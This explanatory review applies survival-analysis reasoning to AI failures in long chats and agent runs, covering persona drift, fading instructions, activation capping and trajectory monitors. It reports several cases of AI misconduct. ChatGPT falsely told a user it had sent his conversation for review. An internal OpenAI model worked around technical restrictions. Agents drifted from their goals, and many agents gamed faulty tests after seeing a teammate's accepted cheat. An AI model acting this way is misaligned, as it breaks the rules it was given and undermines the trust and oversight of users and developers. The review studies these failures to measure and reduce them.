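The Cox model assumes that each feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn (the proportional-hazards assumption). Prompt-to-prompt drift violated this assumption in tests (p = 0.032 in the basic model and 0.021 in a more detailed one). The effect of a sharp change therefore seems to depend on when it happens, and a single hazard ratio such as 4.7 is only an average over turns.

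This assumption does not require constant risk. A Cox model can fit a hazard that rises steeply, as long as it rises by the same factor for every kind of conversation. A violation implies that risk changes with the turn number for at least some kinds of conversation, since the ratio of two constant hazards would be constant. But the change may appear only in the average risk across conversations of that kind, while the risk within each conversation stays constant.

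Suppose that half of a model's correct answers are shaky, with a 20% risk of being dropped at each turn, that the other half are firm, with a 1% risk, and that an aggressive user triples both risks. The average hazard among the remaining answers is then 3 times as high with the aggressive user as without at turn 1, 2.1 times as high at turn 2 and 0.9 times as high at turn 4, because by then the aggressive user has talked the model out of nearly all the shaky answers. The data would therefore violate the assumption of a constant hazard ratio, even though the aggressive user triples the risk for each answer at every turn.

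The test conversations give a more direct sign that risk rose, though the sample is small. If the hazard were constant, the 88 failures in 140 conversations would have come at about turn 3.9 on average, but they came at turn 5.7. Frailty can't explain this, because it makes failures come earlier. Self-conditioning can't either, because the study stopped at the first wrong answer. Repeated pressure may have made the models more likely to fail, or the more persuasive challenges may have tended to come later.

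### Waiting for a second marshmallow

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted a psychology experiment in which children could eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent had to answer "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating ended the run, and waiting through all 20 steps earned the second marshmallow.

The prompts could describe the agent as a child, an adult or a senior, and include how much it liked marshmallows. They also varied in whether the agent saw other agents' choices and whether it had to question itself before deciding. Eight models, all from 2024 or 2025, produced 84,540 runs.

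Agents ate the marshmallow in 17.6% of the runs, including 6.2% in which they ate it at the first opportunity. Among agents that waited at least once, the risk of eating it averaged about 0.7% per step, roughly a ninth of the risk at the first decision. But the models differed a great deal.

| Shape of the hazard | Models | Runs in which the agent ate |
|---|---|---|
| Near-flat | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku | 15 and 267 |
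| Early spike | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-20b | 4,545 and 1,363 |
| Early and late peaks | Llama 3.1 8B, Devstral Small | 2,123 and 1,183 |
| Described inconsistently | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek 3.1 | 934 and 3,350 |

The counts exclude 245 runs in which the agent's stated reason fitted none of the study's categories. The paper describes Qwen3-235B as near-flat in one place and as having an early spike in another. It puts DeepSeek 3.1 both among the early-spike models and in a separate "context-sensitive" group. One caption lists Llama 3.1 8B as an early-spike model, though the rest of the paper describes it as having two peaks.

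The assigned character had the largest effect. At each step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for a child as for an adult, and 5.6 times as high for a senior as for an adult. Agents described as craving marshmallows had about four times the odds of eating of agents with no stated preference. Seeing other agents' choices made no detectable difference, and requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds of eating by 10%.

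When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, the early spike shrank and almost every agent waited to the end. The fall in average risk is therefore at least partly a frailty effect, caused by differences between the personas in the prompts. Risk may also fall within a single run, because an agent that has already answered "I wait" several times may continue the pattern. Changing the agent's earlier answers would test this, but the researchers did not try it.

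The late peak is harder to explain as a mixture, because runs with risky prompts should already have ended by then. The agents' stated reasons also changed. In the first six minutes, 43% of the agents that ate mentioned desire or temptation. In the last six, 16% did, while 42% weighed costs against benefits and 20% cited tiredness or boredom. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models have learned how people write about waiting and are not running out of willpower.

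It is also debatable whether eating the marshmallow is a failure. The rules allow it at any time, and an agent told to be a child who craves marshmallows is arguably staying in character when it eats one. A run can count as inconsistent here because the model followed its persona.

### Instructions that fade

Assigned personas usually come from a system prompt, which is text that a chatbot's developer places before the conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that the prompt's influence fades. They gave each of two copies of the same model its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French," and had the copies talk to each other for eight turns. At each turn, they also asked one copy a standard question in place of its partner's message, and a short program checked whether the answer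 still followed that copy's instruction.

In a test of 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's, which it could only infer from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 also drifted. The researchers suggested that declining attention to the system prompt caused the drift. In a smaller Llama model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed about level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They acknowledged that this was only a correlation. The adoption of the partner's instruction also suggests that the partner's messages influenced the model directly, not only by reducing attention to the system prompt.

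Two copies of a model talking to each other may drift more easily than a model talking to a person. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) argues that without a human partner, a model's character moves towards whatever its training reinforced most.

Later work with simulated users found the same decline in newer models and longer conversations. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) took instructions about style and format from real chats, such as avoiding all pronouns, and tested whether 11 models kept following them in 50-turn conversations. When the user gave one instruction at the start, the share of replies that followed it fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it fell by about 11%.

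These figures are closer to a per-step error rate than to a first-error hazard, because they count every reply. Some of the decline may also be due to truncation. When a conversation outgrew a model's context, the software dropped the oldest turns, which may have included the instruction.

The most informative test replaced the instruction every five or ten turns. After each replacement, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. The decline therefore seems to depend on how long ago the user gave the instruction, or on what the model has written since, rather than on models getting worse at following instructions in general as a conversation lengthens.

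After an instruction was replaced, though, accuracy often fell faster than it had after the first instruction, possibly because the context now contained many replies written under the old instruction, which competed with the new one. Models also did worse when three instructions arrived one at a time than when all three came at the start, much as they did when Laban and colleagues split up a task description. Canaverde and colleagues did not replace non-compliant replies with compliant ones, so their results can't show how much of the fading is due to self-conditioning.

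### Reminding a model of its role

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and each side sent 14 messages per conversation. Four models rated every stretch of four messages on an 18-item ADHD symptom scale that runs from 0 to 54.

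Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. It fell about 8 points between the first two ratings, and later drops averaged about 2.4 points. The researchers also tried several kinds of reminder, each of which the model saw only while writing its next reply.

| Reminder | Average final score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder of the persona, fixed schedule | 10.9 | 22% |
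| Full persona description, fixed schedule | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instruction about specific behaviour, when the score had moved | 18.9 | 87% |

The first two kinds of reminder worked about as well on a fixed schedule as when a monitor triggered them. Their effect was brief. With the full description, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals that included a reminder and fell by 5.2 over those without one. This suggests the model could still play the role but needed a recent reminder.

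The 87% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the system that wrote those instructions could see the scores on the same 18 items the study used to measure success. A falling score also may not always mean the model is losing its role. A real student might describe fewer symptoms once the conversation had moved on from the events of the day, and the raters saw only the latest four messages.

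Leins and colleagues found that the persona was still fading at the end of the conversations, whereas Dongre and colleagues saw drift settle around a steady level. The two studies measured different things. The customer's goal also keeps coming up in a customer-service task, but the friend in Leins and colleagues' conversations never restated the student's persona.

### Locating the assistant among other characters

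A chatbot with no system prompt also has a character, which comes from its training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token.

They began with a list of 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and hive. Each model answered 240 questions in each role, using five different prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model checked whether the answers really expressed the role. The average activations over the answers that passed became the vector for that role. The researchers did the same for answers that the model gave as its ordinary self, then subtracted one average from the other:

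Assistant Axis = average for the ordinary assistant − average over all the roles

The result is a direction in the space of activations. The further a reply's activations lie along it, the more the model resembles its usual assistant persona. A statistical method that identifies the main difference among the roles, without using the ordinary assistant's answers, produced nearly the same direction in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, and ghosts and bards were at the other.

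To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues changed the activations while the models wrote. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on a role completely. When asked to act as a debugger and give its name, Qwen normally said it was Qwen, but with the activations pushed it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

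### Which conversations move a model along the axis

The researchers then had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each simulated user held 100 conversations with each tested model on each of four subjects (coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI). All three tested models stayed close to their usual position in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed their emotional problems or questioned the model about its own awareness.

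Turn number alone can't predict drift, since conversations of the same length drifted by very different amounts. The content of the user's messages predicted drift much better. Practical questions, technical explanations and requests to edit a text kept models near the assistant end. They drifted when users confided in them, pressed them to reflect on their own nature, asked them to describe their experiences, or wanted writing in a particular voice.

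Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position. Across 15,000 user messages for each model, the content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

If they are right, a long conversation would be riskier because it had reached a riskier subject, and the same message would be almost as risky at the start of a new chat. The hazard from this kind of drift would then depend mostly on the current message rather than on what came before it.

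However, the analysis doesn't fully separate the effect of the latest message from the effect of the history. A message about grief usually comes from a conversation about emotional problems, and a message about software from a conversation about coding. The latest message would therefore predict the model's position even if the earlier turns were the real cause. The 10% figure doesn't separate the two effects either, because the size of a move depends on the previous position, which the latest message doesn't show.

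Earlier turns can also affect the model by changing what the user writes. Someone who receives an encouraging reply to a strange theory may write a stranger message next. The model's position would then closely follow the latest message, but its own earlier replies would have partly shaped that message.

A better test would be to send the same message after different histories, and one of the study's examples comes close to this. A user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, which moved its activations far from the assistant end. Qwen answered every unethical request at that stage. The user then made several ordinary requests for explanations, and Qwen's activations returned to their usual range even though the role-play instruction was still in the context. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts.

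So the drift was reversible without a restart, but the history still seems to have mattered. Qwen did not refuse in half of the attempts, whereas without such role-play instructions the three models gave harmful answers to only 0.5% to 4.5% of a set of harmful questions, so activations may return to normal before behaviour does.

### Drift and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's position on the axis predicts harmful replies. They started 2,750 conversations by giving the model a role and an unrelated question, which placed it at different points along the axis. They followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, such as a question about ransomware. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model went on to give harmful replies, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. When the first reply was at the assistant end, harmful replies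 were very rare.

Distance from the assistant persona explains only part of the risk. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but the model gave more harmful replies as the demon. Leaving the assistant's usual range makes harm possible, but whether harm occurs depends largely on the character the model adopts. The prompt assigned these roles, so the test doesn't show that drifting to the same position over many turns would be equally dangerous.

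To limit drift, the researchers used a method they call activation capping. At selected layers of the model (the successive stages of its computation), it changes the activations h to

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the activations are at 2, the formula adds 3 units in the direction of the assistant. If they are already at 5 or above, it changes nothing. The best results came from setting τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in the original role-play data, which was roughly where the ordinary assistant's replies lay.

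The tests used prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona willing to do harm. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies in 65% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Capping Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, which would still leave them in about a quarter to a third of cases. It did not lower the models' overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved the scores slightly. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so results on new ones might be somewhat worse.

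The evidence that capping helps in long conversations comes from a few examples. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen was cautious at first but later told the user, whose family was worried, "You're touching the edges of something real". When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen stayed cautious throughout. Because the user's messages were the same, the difference must have come from capping and its effect on later replies.

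None of the three was a leading model even when the study appeared, and none reasoned before answering. The users were simulated, though people checked that the transcripts seemed natural. It is unknown whether the newest models drift in the same conversations.

### Persona drift in coding sessions

*ContextEcho* studied newer models in coding, which Lu and colleagues found to be one of the safest subjects. It collected 57 real sessions between people and coding agents, some of them thousands of steps long. At various points, the researchers copied the session and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. Using a copy kept the question from affecting the rest of the session. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but answer "Python" after hours of coding.

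Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant style. To separate the effect of content from that of length, the researchers compared each session with meaningless filler text of the same length. After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler.

Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly as the sessions went on. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had similar effects, so the cause seems to be the general character of coding work rather than a particular sequence of events. Compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the context with a summary, made almost no difference on average.

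The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lu and colleagues measured activations while models answered coding questions, whereas *ContextEcho* interrupted the work to ask about something else. A more casual answer about a favourite language is also very different from a harmful reply. The drift did cause some practical problems in one session, where several models wrote far more than they should have when asked for a single command.

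The size of the drift is uncertain. Across the 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.165 points lower after real work than after filler, but when five models did the scoring, they disagreed about whether there was any drop. In the comparison of 23 models, every model continued a session that Claude had produced, so some may have been imitating Claude's style.

A reminder of about 78 tokens, inserted once before the question, brought nearly every model back to the usual style. But the reminder included a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which is close to the expected answer to a question about its favourite language. On other tests of whether models kept to a required format, a similar message that did not mention the persona worked just as well.

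In September 2026 the researchers added newer models and found large differences between them. Claude Opus 5 drifted the most, by 1.2 points, while GPT-6 hardly drifted and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

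## Safety failures in long real-world chats and agent runs

Most of the persona studies relied on simulated users, but public concern about long conversations comes mainly from harm to real users. In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had confided in for months, assisted in his suicide, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

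Shortly afterwards, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT may recommend a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI is claiming that the risk of failure at each turn rises as a chat goes on, not just that long chats have more turns. Its admission is some evidence, since it can see far more conversations than outside researchers can, but it gave no failure rates for short and long chats. It also wrote that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". The model's parameters don't change during a chat, so any decline has to come from the growing context.

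Allan Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT is one of the best documented cases. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged his grandiose delusions. With Brooks's permission, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler analysed more than a million words of the transcripts for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

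When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had sent the conversation for human review, and repeated this hours later. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do this. The false claim came at the end of a very long exchange, but we can't tell from a single transcript whether the length made a difference, because ChatGPT might have been just as likely to make the claim in the first reply of a new chat.

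### Which conversations become long

A larger collection of logs has a similar limitation. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues gathered 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many belonged to a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. People whose chatbots had responded well had little reason to take part, so the logs can't show how often long conversations cause harm.

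Declarations of romantic interest, and claims by the chatbot to be sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers note that these topics could prolong a conversation or result from a long one. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romance or friendship, which gives some support to the first possibility. The chatbot's behaviour then partly determines the conversation's length, much as agent runs that are going wrong tend to take more steps.

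People in distress may also chat for longer. Suppose that 1% of ten-turn chats and 20% of 200-turn chats involve a user in distress. Each reply to such a user has a 1% chance of being unsafe, compared with 0.01% for other users, and neither figure changes during a chat. About 0.02% of replies in the short chats are then unsafe, compared with 0.21% in the long ones. The failure rate per reply is about ten times as high in the long chats, even though no chat becomes riskier as it goes on.

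This difference is separate from the greater number of chances to fail, so correcting for the number of turns doesn't remove it. Comparing early and late replies to the same users would help, but users' messages may also become more serious over time. Sending the same message after different histories avoids that problem.

### The same message after different histories

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) ran a test of this kind on conversations from 18 users who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. The researchers cut the transcripts into passages of up to 20 messages. For each user message, the tested model received the preceding transcript and wrote one reply. Each test used the original transcript, so the model's new replies never affected later ones. GPT-5.1 judged each reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

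The researchers put earlier messages from the same conversation in front of the passage to measure the effect of history. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They counted only one reply per test, so extra chances to fail can't explain the increase.

The way passages were selected may still explain some of the difference. Only passages late in a long conversation can have 350 messages before them, while the baseline seems to include passages from any point in a conversation. Later passages may be harder to handle, so the paper also plots some results for GPT-5.4 using a uniform set of passages.

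The chatbot's earlier behaviour might also be responsible, so the researchers adjusted for how often it had already behaved in the same way. An extra 100 messages was still associated with about four percentage points more delusional behaviour and four points less discouragement of harm. Sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and replies that facilitated harm showed no clear change. This adjustment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the added messages also contain more of the user's beliefs. A comparison with filler text of the same length, as in *ContextEcho*, would help to separate the two.

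*DelusionEval* also shows that choosing conversations because they went badly can overstate how often a model fails. The original replies, at least 64% of them by GPT-4o, showed delusional behaviour 86.2% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote new replies to the same messages, the rate was 50.3%. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had picked harmful conversations, which would include some unusually bad replies. Differences between the original ChatGPT service and the test, such as stored memories or hidden instructions, may also have contributed.

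Newer models often did better, though not on every measure. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of replies. It discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant cases, compared with 25.0% for the original replies. However, Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship-affirming behaviour more often (27.0%) than the smaller Haiku 4.5 (13.6%).

A troubling history can affect different models in opposite directions. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) used one conversation between GPT-5 Instant and a researcher playing a user who gradually came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. Five other models then answered the same 16 prompts with no history, with the first 50 turns, or with all 116, and people rated the answers.

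GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe as the conversation history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant responded with stronger safety measures. They sometimes took responsibility for earlier replies, which GPT-5 Instant had written, before redirecting the user. Every model saw the same conversation, so selection can't explain these differences.

That conversation became more extreme as it went on, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. It also covers only one fictional user. But it rules out the claim that more history makes every model less safe. For the two safer models, the earlier turns seem to have served as evidence that the user needed help.

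### When the user's messages become more serious

A fixed script makes models easier to compare, but it does not by itself separate the effect of the turn number from the effect of the message's difficulty. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 models, one message a day. The script followed a user from mild unusual experiences to psychotic beliefs. Four raters judged when each model began to treat the situation as a possible mental health problem.

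Three Claude 4.5 models did so between days 3 and 6, and two versions of GPT-5.1 did so on days 7 and 14. Six others, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took until day 21 or later. The remaining four (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5) never did.

Most models therefore became better at recognising the problem as the conversation went on, probably because the signs became clearer, but missing those signs also had more serious consequences. Sending the day 21 message without the previous 20 days of conversation would show whether that history helped or hindered recognition. The study had only one conversation per model, so chance may also have affected the exact day each model recognised the problem.

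Models that recognized the problem did not always give the same advice. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the problem as clinical from day 21, but never suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot. The three Claude 4.5 models gave that advice on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. Risk could therefore appear to fall during a conversation if a study counts missed warning signs, but not if it counts failures to suggest a break.

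The largest of these clinical evaluations, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, also used simulated users. Its framework, SIM-VAIL, creates 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities, including depression and psychosis, with six aims a user might have, such as getting the chatbot to agree with them. The researchers ran 810 conversations with nine models, three for each profile with each model. No conversation lasted more than ten turns, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

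The University of Oxford, one of the institutions involved in the study, reports that concerning behaviour was widespread but significantly less common in newer models. Risk often built up gradually as apparently supportive replies reinforced the user's difficulties. When the researchers replaced one concerning reply early in a conversation, later exchanges were safer.

That result is better evidence of path dependence than the gradual rise in risk is, because the researchers changed the history themselves. It resembles the finding by Li, Li and colleagues that changing one earlier reply often rescued a failed task. But the simulated user also read the new reply, so the improvement may come partly from less troubling user messages.

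The framework is designed to put chatbots under stress, so its results don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Ten turns are also far too few to test OpenAI's statement about safeguards in very long chats.

### OpenAI's later measurements

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The meaning of this figure depends on whether it counts replies or conversations. If 5% of replies are unsafe and the risk is constant, about 40% of ten-reply conversations contain at least one unsafe reply. If 5% of ten-reply conversations contain an unsafe reply, the risk per reply is about 0.5%. In either case, we can't tell whether safety declines with length without a matching figure for short conversations.

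In May 2026 OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT for conversations in which risk emerges over time. A request can seem harmless by itself but mean something different after earlier signs of distress or an intention to hurt someone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in internal tests built to be difficult, safe responses in long conversations increased by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others.

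OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% increase in the share of safe responses could leave many failures or few. A rise from 30% to 45% would still leave more than half the responses unsafe, while a rise from 60% to 90% would remove three-quarters of the failures.

The May update also addresses a kind of dependence on history other than self-conditioning. What the user said earlier can change the correct response to a message, even if nothing has gone wrong with the model. In that case, starting a new chat would remove the warning signs and could make an unsafe answer more likely.

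OpenAI's remedy is to let ChatGPT carry some of that information forward in "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that a separate model writes when there is a serious concern. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across separate conversations increased by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases involving harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note could mislead the model in later chats, just as an error can affect the rest of a single conversation.

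### Judging a whole agent run

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) also describes safety problems in long agent runs. It concerns an internal model that can work for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model sometimes worked around technical restrictions that would have stopped earlier models. OpenAI paused access and restored it after adding safeguards.

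Part of OpenAI's explanation is compatible with constant risk, since a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. But OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model stayed within them for longer.

OpenAI gave no figures for this improvement. Canaverde and colleagues saw a similar decline in chatbots. In an agent, the decline may not be visible right away, because an agent that forgets a rule against publishing its results can't break it until it has results to publish.

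OpenAI also concluded that judging each action separately is not enough, because a series of acceptable actions can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. Suppose an agent may spend up to $50 per purchase without asking, and it makes 40 purchases of $50 each. A monitor that checks one purchase at a time will find no failure, even though the agent has spent $2,000.

In this example, whether the next purchase is acceptable depends on the earlier ones, so a monitor has to consider the history even if the agent is no more likely to make a purchase at step 40 than at step 1. Researchers who measure a hazard for this kind of failure have to define the event for the sequence so far, not just for the latest action.

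OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole trajectory of a run and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI cautioned that the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. The test also used known kinds of failure, so it provides little evidence of how well the monitor would detect new ones.

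### Agents that lose sight of their goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) measured it over more than 100,000 tokens. In some tests, the environment pressured agents to pursue a competing goal. In others, an agent first had to pursue a different goal as a means to an end and then return to the original one. The models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by current standards.

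All the agents drifted to some extent. Further experiments suggested that they became more likely to continue patterns in their context as the context grew. If so, spending a long time on a temporary goal would increase drift both by lengthening the context and by adding examples of the agent pursuing the wrong goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in a simulation where an agent trades stocks for a fictional hedge fund and has to maximise profits. Most of the leading models kept to the goal even under pressure. But when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from it, they often drifted too.

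These newer agents therefore had a low risk of starting to drift but a much higher risk of continuing drift already under way. A test that starts every run with a clean history would miss this weakness. The weakness could matter whenever one agent takes over another's work, such as when a company replaces the model in the middle of a project or has a cheaper model do the early steps.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

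Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from others working alongside them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments, whose plans were fixed before the data came in. The experiments covered 20,111 agents and six frontier models, but about 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code aimed at passing specific tests, and they had to report a task they could not complete. An honest agent would fail the test or report it, while a cheating agent would make its program return the wrong answer needed to pass.

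Vaid found that only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, then put agents in teams that shared a record of their submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The difference between 94% and 4% may be partly due to the problems, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat could lead its teammates to cheat too. In other experiments, Vaid removed this source of frailty by controlling what each agent saw. The table shows some results for GPT-5.6 Luna.

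| What changed | Share cheating without the change | Share cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| The record included one accepted cheat | 44% | 96% |
| A note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent warned the team about an unlabelled cheat | 64% | 21% |
| The agent had seen an accepted cheat on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |
| A fresh agent had notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 32% | 39% |

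The first row's baseline is much higher than 7% because the team instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Adding that sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. One accepted cheat still more than doubled the rate, but the increase is smaller than the gap between 7% and 94%.

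All 84 agents cheated when the record showed an accepted cheat as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when it showed the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. Self-conditioning may therefore be one case of a more general tendency to follow examples in the context, whoever wrote them.

The last two rows compare continuing a conversation with starting a new one. After an agent saw a cheat accepted, later cheating rose by 38 percentage points when the same agent continued, but by only 7 when a new agent received written notes. Most of the effect disappeared without the old context, as one would expect if the context caused it.

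Agents that share a record also don't fail independently. Suppose 7% of agents in a team of 16 cheat at first. Each agent then has a 66% chance of having at least one teammate that cheated. If the record marks those cheats as accepted, and agents cheat 94% of the time when a teammate has cheated and 4% of the time when none has, about 64% will cheat in the next round. Multiplying the risk of one isolated agent by the number of agents would greatly underestimate how many cheat.

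Catching a cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected code would prevent this. Warnings worked better before a cheat had been accepted than afterwards. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, and 82% cheated when it was labelled as accepted.

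Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. When the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where none of 3,055 agents cheated.

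Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model tested and two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

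## What each view implies for testing

A developer measuring how often a chatbot gives unsafe advice or an agent cheats can run only a limited number of test turns. With 3,000 turns, the developer could test 3,000 single questions, 300 ten-turn conversations or 30 hundred-turn conversations. The choice makes no difference if risk is constant, but if risk depends on the history, the developer may learn nothing about long conversations from single questions.

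### What a clean test record shows

Suppose that every turn has the same hazard h. The chance of getting through N turns without a failure is then (1 − h)^N. With 95% confidence, the highest hazard that a clean record allows is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − h)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − h) = −2.996. When h is small, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, so

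h ≈ 3 / N

This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. By this rule, 3,000 turns without a failure mean the hazard is probably below 0.1%.

If the risk of failure on each turn is a constant h, the probability of seeing no failures depends only on the total number of turns. Thirty clean runs of 100 turns have a probability of ((1 − h)^100)^30 = (1 − h)^3000, the same as one clean run of 3,000 turns. Engineers have long relied on this property. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes a tester who has no particular reason to doubt constant risk, waits for a set number of failures and then judges the equipment by the total time on test.

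At a hazard of 0.1% per turn, 9.5% of hundred-turn conversations fail. To show that at least 99% of hundred-turn conversations succeed, a developer would need about 30,000 turns without a failure. If failures occur, the best estimate of the hazard is the number of failures divided by the number of turns. According to Quality Digest, the precision of this estimate depends mainly on how many failures the tester sees. The typical error is about 32% with ten failures and about 10% with 100.

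The total number of replies tested is all that matters only if conversations are also equally risky. Suppose one user in 100 raises a dangerous subject, each reply to such a user has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and all other replies are safe. In 3,000 single-turn tests with different users, a tester would expect six failures. Thirty 100-turn tests also total 3,000 replies, but there is a 74% chance that none of them includes such a user, in which case they would show no failures. The hazard is constant within every conversation, yet the long tests are more likely to miss the problem because they cover fewer users.

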